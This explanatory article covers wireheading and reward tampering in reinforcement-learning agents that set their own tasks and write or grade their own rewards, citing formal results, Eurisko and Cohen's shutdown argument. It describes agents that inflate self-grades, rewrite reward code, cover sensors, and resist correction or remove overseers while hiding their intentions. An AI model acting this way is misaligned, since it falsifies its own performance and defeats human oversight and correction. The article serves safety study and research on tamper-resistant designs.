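# Wireheading in agents that write their own reward functions

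## What is an agent that writes its own reward function?

Reinforcement learning trains software by scoring what it does. The software, called the agent, tries things, receives a number called reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that gets more of it. In most systems, a person decides what gets rewarded. Some researchers want the agent to do part of that job by inventing its own tasks, judging its own attempts, or writing the code that judges them. An agent that writes the judging code can make it always give the maximum reward. This failure is called wireheading, which means getting high reward by controlling the mechanism that produces or measures it, instead of doing what that mechanism was meant to measure.

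### Reinforcement learning in one living room

Suppose a household robot has to tidy a living room. At any moment the room is in some state, such as three toys on the floor, a basket in the corner and the robot by the door. The robot takes an action, such as rolling forward or closing its gripper, and the room changes to a new state. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions, nowadays usually a neural network that turns camera images into motor commands. The reward function assigns a number to what happened. A simple one gives 1 point whenever a toy lands in the basket and 0 otherwise.

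Training aims at a high total over the whole attempt, called the return. If only the next reward counted, the robot would have no reason to cross the room for a toy, since crossing the room pays nothing. Most systems also discount, which means that later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ (gamma) is a fixed number between 0 and 1, so that

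return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9. One policy carries the toys over one at a time and scores at steps 3, 6 and 9. Another gathers all three and drops them in together at step 8. Both earn 3 points, but the discounted return is about 1.65 for the separate trips and 1.29 for the single trip. The scoring rule therefore leads training to favour separate trips, which nobody asked for, even though the single trip finishes the room sooner.

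The robot discovers all this by trial and error. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that, in the standard setup, the agent receives rewards for the steps it experiences but has no access to the reward function. The robot can learn that putting toys in baskets earns reward, but it cannot read or edit the rule.

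### Why researchers want to hand the job over

An engineer normally writes the reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes it as typically a computer program running on a machine near the agent. When an agent trains on many goals at once, the experimenters usually still choose the goals and supply a reward function for each.

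One reason to change the arrangement is the labour it requires. People have to think up each new task and write a test that detects success. A learner that improves quickly can run out of useful tasks before people have written more.

The other reason comes from research on open-ended learning, which aims to build agents that keep acquiring new skills indefinitely. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) call a process open-ended if, from time to time and without limit, it produces things that an observer finds novel, such as goals or reward functions. They object to an earlier definition in which every task comes with a reward function from outside, because designers cannot write reward functions in advance for tasks they cannot foresee. That seems right for unforeseeable tasks, but it has less force for a robot whose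 new tasks are all variations on tidying, since one general test might cover most of them.

An agent that writes its own reward function is harder to evaluate, even when nothing goes wrong. An engineer who wrote the reward function can use it to measure progress, for instance by checking the agent's success rate on goals held back from training. An agent that makes up its own goals may learn skills that nobody listed, and an outsider can learn very little from a high score on the agent's own scale. Colas and colleagues therefore use indirect measures, such as how much of the environment the agent explores, how quickly it learns tasks that people set it afterwards, and how human judges assess it.

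### Autotelic agents

An autotelic agent generates its own goals and learns to reach them. The word comes from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end or goal), and Colas and colleagues proposed using it for a type of agent that developmental robotics and reinforcement learning had arrived at together. Developmental roboticists tried to model how children learn. Children explore a great deal without external rewards, so the roboticists built in "intrinsic motivations", internal rewards for things like novelty, surprise or growing competence. Reinforcement learning researchers had worked out how to train one agent on many goals. That idea goes back to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993, and in 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues showed that a single neural network could take in both the current state and the current goal. Researchers call this kind of policy goal-conditioned. Adding a goal generator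 to a goal-conditioned agent makes it autotelic.

The survey formally defines a goal as a pair, *g* = (*z*, *R*). Here *z* is a compact description of the goal, such as the coordinates of a block or the sentence "put the toys in the basket", and *R* is a function that measures progress towards it. An agent that invents entirely new goals therefore has to get an *R* for each of them.

### Choosing the task, grading the attempt, writing the grader

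An agent can be "autotelic" without writing its own reward function, *R*. Colas and colleagues apply the word to any system that selects its own goals, including simple ones in which programmers fixed the list of goals and every reward function beforehand. For wireheading, it matters a great deal which of these tasks the agent does itself, so we distinguish three degrees of self-authorship.

The mildest form is choosing the task. The robot decides to shelve books today instead of collecting toys, and the programmers' code scores it either way. It may choose bad or overly easy tasks, but it cannot make a failed attempt count as a success. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes a small language model that set its own tasks over many runs and could keep notes in a file. It decided to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs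 that test for square numbers. It sometimes repeated a task because it had not noted that the task was finished. The model chose poorly and lost track of its work, but it could not inflate a score because it was not training on one.

An agent can grade its own attempt even when somebody else sets the task. The robot looks round the room and reports a number between 0 and 1, which becomes its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) studies language models that write an answer and then grade it, with the grade used as the reward. The reward calculation doesn't check the grade against the quality of the answer.

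How much power an agent gains by writing its own reward function depends on which parts of the system count as the agent. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) built an agent for a text-based kitchen with goals such as slicing a yellow potato or putting the knife in the cutlery drawer. A language model proposes goals, reads the record of each attempt and judges which goals the agent reached. A separate policy acts and learns. The system as a whole computes its own rewards, and its designers describe it that way. But training adjusts only the policy, not the language model, so the policy cannot simply assign itself more reward. To get reward for a goal it did not reach, it would have to produce a record that the language model misjudges.

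The furthest degree is writing the program that grades. A reward program for the tidy room could be as short as this:

```python
def tidy_room(room):
    for item in room.visible_items():
        if item.on_floor and not item.is_furniture:
            return 0
    return 1
```

The program checks every item the camera can see and returns 0 if anything other than furniture is lying on the floor, and 1 otherwise. Many kinds of goals can be written this way. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom, collected 98 of them, and translated each by hand into a small programming language. Each program describes the play and gives the scoring rule, and it returns a score when run on a record of what the player did.

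They then built a model that writes new games in the same language. Human raters scored the generated games that resembled human-made ones about the same as the human-made games, on measures including fun and creativity. Yet one generated game multiplied the player's tally by 0.4 for no apparent reason. That is harmless in a game, but it shows that a reward program can run and look natural while containing a rule that nobody would have asked for. Large language models now write reward code for robots too, usually with some outside check on which programs are kept.

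An agent with this power could also write:

```python
def tidy_room(room):
    return 1
```

This is valid code, and it returns the maximum reward in every state of the room. No genuine test of tidiness can return more, and Africa and Ting formalize this in a short proof.

Much of the recent evidence comes from self-play, in which a model learns from opponents or tasks it produces itself. A proposer invents a task, a solver attempts it, and a verifier (such as a code interpreter, proof checker or test suite) checks whether the attempt succeeded. The proposer and solver are often the same language model, as in Absolute Zero, where the model sets itself programming problems and a code interpreter checks the answers.

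### Wireheading, reward hacking and reward tampering

The history of the word "wireheading" starts with experiments on rats. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that a rat will learn to do things to get a small electric current in certain parts of its brain. The discovery was an accident. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints Olds's own account, in which an electrode missed its target and the animal kept returning to the corner of the box where it had last received a shock. Olds then withheld food from the rat for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. The rat received the current halfway down the right arm. It learned to go to that point, stopped there every time, and never reached the food.

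In later experiments, the animals could press a pedal to switch on the current. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, recorded rates as high as 7,000 presses an hour, and found that rats would cross a more painful electrified grid for the current than hungry rats would cross for food. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing for as long as their bodies allowed. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down as if they had had enough. People often say that the rats forgot to eat and sleep, which simplifies these results a little.

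The word "wireheading" came later, from science fiction. It is usually credited to Larry Niven, whose stories from 1969 onwards feature addicts with a wire in the brain's pleasure centre. AI researchers borrowed it for agents that manipulate their own reward signal. The comparison is imperfect because the experimenters implanted the electrode and built the pedal that the rat pressed, whereas an agent that writes its own reward function also builds the pedal.

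Reward hacking is a broader term than wireheading. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines it as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, either because the scoring is flawed or because a bug in the environment lets the agent skip the challenge, and notes that the boundary between the two cases is fuzzy. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had already treated reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading. Their example was an office-cleaning robot, rewarded for an office free of messes, that disables its vision so that it won't find any.

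Reward tampering falls between the two. Everitt and colleagues use the term for inappropriate influence on the reward process, whether on the reward function or on its input. They exclude "gaming", in which the agent exploits a badly chosen reward function without interfering with it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes the same distinction and classes both gaming and tampering as reward hacking.

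Sources disagree on where wireheading belongs in this scheme. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, uses the word only for rewriting the reward function's source code. Africa and Ting use it for any manipulation of the measurement process, and *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) applies it to agents that raise an internal "needs met" signal without doing the task. These definitions diverge when applied to three things the tidying robot could do: pile the toys on the sofa, so that the floor really is clear; cover its camera, so that the program detects no items; or replace the program with `return 1`.

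| What the robot does | Everitt and colleagues | *Causal Machine Learning* | Africa and Ting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Piles toys on the sofa | gaming, not tampering | none of its kinds of tampering | reward hacking, not wireheading |
| Covers the camera | tampering with the input | input tampering, not wireheading | wireheading |
| Rewrites the program | tampering with the reward function, "sometimes called wireheading" | wireheading | wireheading |

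The broad sense suits self-authored rewards best, because an agent that grades itself can inflate its marks without touching any source code.

The choice of label matters because the fixes differ: Africa and Ting argue that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better-specified reward, while wireheading calls for a system in which the agent cannot control its reward at all. This distinction is hard to apply to an agent that writes its own reward program. Specifying the reward well is now the agent's job, so there may be no engineer left to fix a bad specification. Everitt and colleagues define reward function tampering by the conditions the user was relying on, which typically include the agent leaving the source code alone. That condition no longer holds when the agent's task is to write the code, and the agent can write `return 1` without unauthorized access. Any rule against doing so has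 to restrict the program's content, and something other than the agent has to enforce it.

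## Why can such an agent give itself the maximum reward?

Ordinary reinforcement learning holds the reward function fixed and searches for a policy that scores well under it. Suppose the search covers the reward function too. Write J(π, R) for the expected discounted return of policy π under reward function R, and let every R pay between 0 and 1 per step. The best the agent can do is then

max J(π, R) = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

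because no step can pay more than 1. The constant function R = 1 reaches this ceiling with any policy at all. With γ at 0.9, a robot that tidies the room scores 10, and so does a robot that never leaves its charger.

The agent learns nothing when every action earns the same reward. Many training algorithms compare each reward with a recent average and make an action more likely if its reward was higher. When every action earns a reward of 1, the average settles at 1, every difference is 0, and the policy stops changing. The reward also gives the agent no incentive to leave this state. Amodei and colleagues made a similar point about reward hacking in general, arguing that an agent won't be inclined to stop once it finds an easy way to get high reward.

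R only has to return 1 in the states that the policy visits, so the constant function is just the most obvious solution. The robot could adopt the goal "the basket is in the corner", which was true before it moved. It could adopt "do something with an object in the room", which almost any behaviour satisfies, or write down whatever its policy already does as the goal. All of these programs would return 0 in some imaginable room, so a filter that rejects constant programs would let them through. They are also hard to tell apart from legitimate easy goals, which a beginner may need for practice.

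### A proof from three assumptions

Africa and Ting prove a related result for agents that can't choose their reward function directly but have an action that raises the measured reward to its maximum. They model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only an observation *o*, not the true state *s* of the world. The intended reward R\*(*s*) depends on the true state, but the agent optimises an implemented reward R̃(*o*) that depends only on the observation.

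A task action changes the observation only by changing the world: the robot picks up a toy, so the camera sees a clear floor. A wireheading action changes the observation directly, as when the robot covers the camera. With rewards between 0 and 1, the proof assumes that:

1. the wireheading action brings an expected reward of 1, whatever the state;
2. no task action brings an expected reward above some limit r_task, which is less than 1;
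3. the wireheading action is available in every state.

An agent that wireheads at every step earns 1/(1 − γ), which no policy can beat. Now let it take one task action first and behave as well as possible afterwards. The first step pays at most r_task, and the rest is worth at most γ/(1 − γ). The difference is

1/(1 − γ) − r_task − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r_task

which is greater than 0. So wireheading beats every task action in every state. If honest work pays at most 0.6 per step, the totals come to:

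| Behaviour | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always wirehead | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| One honest step, then wirehead | at most 0.6 | at most 9.6 | at most 99.6 |
| Always honest | at most 0.6 | at most 6 | at most 60 |

An agent loses at least 0.4 points by acting honestly for a single step, whatever the discount factor γ. If it stays honest permanently, it loses more the more far-sighted it is, at least 4 points when γ is 0.9 and at least 40 when γ is 0.99.

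Africa and Ting then apply the lemma to their self-grading language models, whose action is a pair (*y*, *g*) of an answer and a grade between 0 and 1. Choosing *g* = 1 always gives the maximum reward, even if *y* is nonsense, so all answers can get the same reward. The models they trained this way inflated their grades. An agent that writes reward programs can likewise get the maximum by writing `return 1`.

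The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. If some action always gives the most reward, it is the best action for an agent that maximises reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), a set of browser demonstrations of reinforcement learning agents, describes wireheading as "almost by definition" the rational choice for such an agent. One of its demonstrations is a grid with a special tile. An agent that steps on the tile can alter its own sensors and get more reward than any amount of ordinary play could give it, because every later reward then reads about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely.

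### The delusion box

An agent doesn't start out knowing that such a tile exists. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) worked out how confident it would have to be before acting on the possibility. They used variants of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and that no real computer could run.

In one setup, a "delusion box" sits between the environment and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent sends an action to the environment and a program to the box. The box runs the program on whatever the environment sends back, and the agent receives the output. At first the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that sets the reward to 1, which has the same effect as changing the reward function to `return 1`. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*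 (2016) formally defines this extreme case as a "self-delusion" that returns the same observed reward whatever the original reward was.

Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box being there, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P, even if the attempt earns nothing in a world without one. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if honest work earns full marks in a world without a box. The first exceeds the second when

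P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work yields a reward of 0.6, the agent will use the box by the time it is 71% sure that the box exists. For a reward of 0.9, the figure is 91%. Both estimates are biased against using the box, so the agent might well switch when it is less sure.

Ring and Orseau also looked at agents that pursue something other than reward. A goal-seeking agent recognises its goal from its observations, so it programs the box to produce observations that satisfy the goal. An agent that tries to predict its next observation programs the box to output something perfectly predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge, by ruling out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing new about the world from output it wrote itself. The goal-seeking case matters most for autotelic agents, because replacing an external reward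 with the agent's own goals doesn't remove the problem if the agent uses observations it can control to judge whether it has met those goals.

### Why observation cannot settle what reward stands for

In the delusion box, reward has a proper source and the agent corrupts it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent can't learn from its observations which source is the proper one. People send a large reward to show that something in the world satisfies them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

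In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that truly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the display, and software reads the digits as the agent's reward. Everything the agent has seen so far fits both what Cohen calls the distal model, in which reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal model, in which reward equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which rules out the distal model and gives the agent a reason to control what the camera sees.

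One of the interviewers asked whether trainers could cover the camera themselves a few times and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that a slightly changed proximal model would still fit what the agent had seen. If the trainers press a button to cancel a reward, the model becomes "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button". Each trick makes the proximal model a bit more complicated, and Cohen thought it worth investigating whether enough of them could lead an agent to disregard the model.

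The argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do, and that it plans rationally, including by running experiments when the information is worth having. It also assumes that the proximal model isn't far less plausible than the distal one, and that the agent gives up little reward by experimenting. Cohen thinks a chess program would fail the plausibility assumption, because "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a story about a computer on Earth that scores the game. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards would give up too much reward by experimenting. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent designed to violate the planning assumption. It values each action by the worst of its plausible hypotheses, so it has little reason to try wireheading.

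An agent that writes its own reward program already knows where its reward comes from, so it doesn't need the experiment with the paper. But if an outside check decides which programs to accept, the ambiguity presumably reappears there, because a record of accepted programs fits both "the check approves good goals" and "reward comes from whatever passes the check".

### Eurisko

The best-known early case of a program raising its own score is Eurisko, which was nothing like an idealised agent. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program made discoveries in fields from set theory to chip design by applying heuristics, or rules of thumb. Eurisko stored its heuristics as data, so heuristics could modify other heuristics and create new ones. Each heuristic had a number called Worth, which reflected how useful it had been.

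One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of nearly 999, about the highest possible. At first Lenat couldn't see what it was doing so well. Close monitoring showed that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent, because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have modified any safeguard he put there. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

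Eurisko generated variations and favoured those with high scores, so H59 scored well by adding its own name to the credits. It did this without a plan or a model of where Worth came from. In other work, Lenat wanted the program to find loopholes. Eurisko designed fleets for a war game in which a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. It proposed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Its fleet won the national tournament in 1981, and a new one won in 1982.

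Lenat reviewed Eurisko's output after every 12 hours or so of machine time, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the tournament win. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, cites Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 judgement that Eurisko's success depended heavily on its user for outside evaluation. H59 is therefore weak evidence of how often a self-scoring system would go wrong without human intervention, but it shows that the failure requires neither foresight nor much intelligence.

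### Testing the premises

All these arguments depend on the agent optimising the reward it actually receives. A planning agent does so by predicting reward and choosing the action with the highest prediction. A trained policy may come to optimise reward without predicting anything, because training strengthens whatever behaviour came before high reward. But training can only strengthen behaviour the agent has tried, so a model that never gives a bad answer full marks is never rewarded for doing so. Africa and Ting's lemma identifies the best policy, but a real training run may produce one that earns much less reward.

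Some researchers object more broadly that a trained agent does not aim for reward. On this view, which the interviewer attributed to a post by Alex Turner, training resembles breeding dogs: the breeder picks the best performer from each litter, and the dogs need not know or care how the breeder chooses. Cohen replied with the example of an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must work out during play what counts as success, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. Cohen calls that observation reward. His reply works for agents that have to discover their goals as they go. It is weaker for a policy that does one narrow job, which Cohen accepts might do well without reasoning about reward at all. A planner can also be designed so that the premise does not hold, by having it use its present reward function to judge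 any proposal to change that function.

The easy action must also be available and stay available. If the reward program runs somewhere the agent can't reach, the lemma doesn't apply. Partial protection can also work. Suppose wireheading gives a reward of 1 per step, but after each such step an overseer has a 10% chance of noticing and switching the agent off for good. With γ at 0.9, constant wireheading is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3, while permanent honesty at 0.6 per step is worth 6. Honesty is worth more as long as the detection rate is above about 7% per step.

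Finally, wireheading increases the agent's reward only if honest scoring would give it less than the maximum. A model that always gets single-digit sums right can honestly award itself the maximum of 1 every time, so wireheading would gain it nothing. This would be reassuring if someone else set the sums, but an agent that sets its own tasks can also guarantee itself the maximum by choosing only tasks it cannot fail, such as putting a basket in the corner when the basket is already there.

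### Would a wireheading agent be idle or dangerous?

Some people expect very capable agents to end up like a robot that writes `return 1` and then sits on its charger, useless but harmless. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* reports a tongue-in-cheek tweet by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who proposed that no superintelligent AI will bother with anything harder than hacking its reward function. The name refers to the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. A blog post called *The Lebowski Theorem* tries to put the argument charitably. In its version, an AI clever enough to kill everyone in order to make more paperclips would find it easier to bribe someone to change its source code, or to fire gamma rays into its own memory until the counter reads the maximum.

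Cohen disagrees because the agent's future reward would still be at risk. He told Hear This Idea that an agent that only hacked itself would expect people to notice and shut it down, so a plan for high long-term reward has to include stopping them. In the overseer example, wireheading was worth 5.3 points with the overseer present and would be worth 10 without one. The risk of shutdown deters a weak agent from wireheading, but it gives an agent strong enough to remove the overseer a reason to do so.

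The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an account of Cohen's research, gives the example of an agent that earns reward when its camera detects a smiling person. The agent glues a photograph of one over the lens, and then might eliminate anyone who could remove it. Unlike a heroin addict, it would not lose its judgement. It could always spend more energy on fortifying its sensors, even against the remote chance of a comet strike, until people had no energy left to grow food. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) mentions, but does not endorse, a scenario in which a wireheading AI might also do best by running many fast copies of itself.

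Ring and Orseau reach a similar conclusion in a simple formal case. They let the environment rewrite the agent's code, which either stays intact or becomes a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box's output to 0. With the box set to 1, the original agent gets full reward for exactly as long as its code survives. Its best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive.

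The two sides are partly describing different agents. With γ at 0.9, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.00003 of a reward now, so a distant comet is irrelevant. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent would not behave as he fears. The agents may also differ in how they evaluate being switched off. `return 1` gives the same score to a working robot and a dismantled one, so an agent that judges the future by what the program would return has no reason to protect the robot. But a dismantled robot receives no reward, which gives an agent that judges the future by the reward it will actually receive a strong reason to protect it.

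For a far-sighted agent of the second kind, Cohen has the better argument. Bach's joke compares how hard two tasks are, but doesn't explain why the agent would stop after the easy one. Cohen's case is weaker when he claims that the agent could seize control and would beat the people trying to prevent it. He doubts that a moderately capable agent would try, since people would shut it down for anything that looked bad. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) concludes that, under the same threat of shutdown, an agent that expected to tamper safely one day would hide its intentions and gather power until then. Its good behaviour in the meantime would be poor evidence that it had no reason to wirehead.

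## Can an agent be built that does not want to rewrite its reward?

Locks and overseers protect a reward function only as long as the agent can't get round them. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work against increasingly capable agents. They and others have looked instead for designs in which an agent could change its reward function but would have no reason to. Most of these designs depend on which reward function the agent uses to evaluate the change.

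In the tidying robot example, γ is 0.9 and honest work is worth 6 in total. If the robot switched to `return 1`, it would sit on its charger in an untidy room. The new program scores that future at 10, and the old program scores it at 0. Since honest work is worth 6, the robot makes the switch if it uses the new program to judge that future, but not if it uses the old one.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

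In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this observation as theorems. At each step, their agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function scores everything the agent has done and observed so far. Ordinary reward is the special case in which the score is the last reward received.

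Write h_k for everything that has happened up to step k, and u_t for the utility function the agent has at step t. An agent deciding at step t could maximise the expected value of either of these sums, with k running from t onwards:

- hedonistic: Σ γ^(k−t) · u_(k+1)(h_k)
- ignorant or realistic: Σ γ^(k−t) · u_t(h_k)

A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the function it will have at that step. Ignorant and realistic agents score the whole future with their current function. The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions even after it changes itself, while the realistic agent expects to act differently after a change.

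Counting from the step after the switch, the three agents would value the robot's options like this:

| Agent | Keep the tidying program | Switch to `return 1` | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 (really 0) | either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | keeps it |

The theorems extend the table's results to the general case. For a hedonistic agent, it is optimal to install the constant function at every step, whatever else the agent does in the world. For an ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent have exactly the same value, so it may damage itself because it has no preference between them.

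The theorem about realistic agents is the reassuring one. If the agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. A policy that would do worse after some observation would have a lower expected score under the original function than the old policy, because the agent gives every possible observation some probability. Adopting it would therefore contradict the assumption that the agent was choosing optimally. The same reasoning applies at each later step. The guarantee covers only situations the agent can get into, so a new policy might contain terrible instructions for a situation that never arises.

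Bill Hibbard proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. The 2016 result drops that condition, so even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily is safe in this sense. The utility function also doesn't have to penalize self-modification, which is useful because some changes are worth making, such as rewriting slow code to run faster.

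Everitt and colleagues admit that it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents perform well as measured by their original function. A designer can use the theorem to identify which calculation the agent has to make, but the agent must still make it without error.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens when it makes small errors. They considered an agent whose choices may fall short of the best available by up to ε (epsilon). Such an agent can accept a modification that does its damage late, because discounting makes late damage look small. In the worst case, the value lost by step t, seen from that step, is

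ε/γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ)

With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the possible loss is about 0.1 by step 23 and reaches the maximum of 10 by step 67. Errors of knowledge are much less dangerous. A perfect optimiser whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step loses at most 0.2, and this limit doesn't grow over time.

These are worst cases for an agent that can modify itself in any way at any moment and that nobody ever corrects. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would deteriorate this badly. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that an almost rational agent would be almost safe. It also makes outside correction more valuable, but a realistic agent resists correction. It will try to keep its utility function even if its designers gave it the wrong one, and it may modify itself to stop learning if they meant it to learn its goals gradually.

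### Does rationality require keeping a goal?

Researchers disagree about whether intelligent agents would avoid rewriting their rewards without being designed to. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to protect its goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system keeps pursuing it. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires this. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so on their view there is no moment when it fails in this way.

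In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one critic described Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The critic argued that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and must keep the goal to get one. Another commenter cited the 2016 theorems and said that Southan must be assuming an agent that doesn't judge the future by its present goal. Southan answered that he was not predicting what any agent will do, and agreed that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it.

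The critics are right about an agent that already plans by its present goal, since that agent will press the button. But planning this way is only one of several possible designs. A commenter distinguished between an agent that maximises the total of V_t0, the values it has today, and one that maximises the total of V_t, the values it will have at each later time. Both objectives are coherent, and the second agent would want to give itself very easy goals immediately. So a designer can't count on intelligence alone to produce the realistic agent, which plans by its present goal.

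### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues, in their later work on reward tampering, use a small grid world to show what realistic planning does when the reward function starts out wrong. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its reward at each step is

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

where each Θ (theta) is a setting equal to +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the initial settings reward rocks by mistake. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also flip either setting itself by stepping on a particular square. An ordinary reward maximiser makes both settings +1 and then collects rocks and diamonds alike.

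The proposed remedy is current-reward-function optimisation. The agent imagines possible futures and scores all of them with the settings it has at the moment of decision. Write S_t for the state of the grid at step t. An agent deciding at step k then changes what it adds up:

- ordinary agent: R(S_(k+1); Θ_(k+1)) + R(S_(k+2); Θ_(k+2)) + …
- current-reward agent: R(S_(k+1); Θ_k) + R(S_(k+2); Θ_k) + …

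The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful according to its current utility function.

To check whether the remedy works, Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward it is maximising. The ordinary agent's diagram contains this chain:

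A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The first action changes the settings, and the new settings change the reward. Scoring everything with Θ₁ removes the arrow from Θ₂ to the reward, but a longer chain survives:

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

New settings would change what the agent does at step 2, which would change the state of the grid at step 3. The current settings will score that state. An agent that plans for this effect is the same as the realistic agent. It wants its later self to keep following the current settings, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks.

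A variant also removes the longer chain. The agent plans as if it would follow its present settings forever, although it will follow whatever settings it has at each later step. Everitt and colleagues call this agent "TI-ignoring", because it ignores the time inconsistency that changing settings cause, and they call an agent that takes those changes into account "TI-considering". The TI-ignoring agent has no reason to flip the settings or avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds.

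In effect, this is the ignorant agent built on purpose. Its indifference could lead it to damage itself, but also lets the user change its goals. Because the agent won't protect its reward function against accidents either, a designer has to decide whether that protection matters more than the user's ability to change the goals. Some familiar algorithms may already lean one way or the other. Q-learning, which values an action by assuming that the best actions will follow it, may ignore later changes, while some versions of SARSA, which uses the actions the agent really takes, may plan for them.

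*The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from this research that an agent treats the process that sets its goals, including the people who specify and enforce them, as one more part of the environment to shape. This fairly describes the ordinary and realistic agents, but it is too strong for the TI-ignoring agent, which leaves the process alone.

The diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, and they rule it out only if there is no influence where they omit an arrow. For instance, the reward function has to be private. If other people can read it, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The reward function also has to score states of the world regardless of which reward function the agent has later. That condition matters a good deal for an agent that chooses its goals, though it may seem like a technicality for one that collects diamonds.

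### Protecting what the reward function sees

A robot that judges every change by its current program may still cover its camera, because doing so leaves the program unchanged. Everitt and colleagues say their theorem has the same gap, since a realistic chess agent won't change its utility function but might alter the chess program to report wins.

One answer is to score more than the latest picture. An observation-utility agent, a design due to Daniel Dewey (2011), has a utility function that takes in the whole history of observations and actions:

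U(o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_m, a_m)

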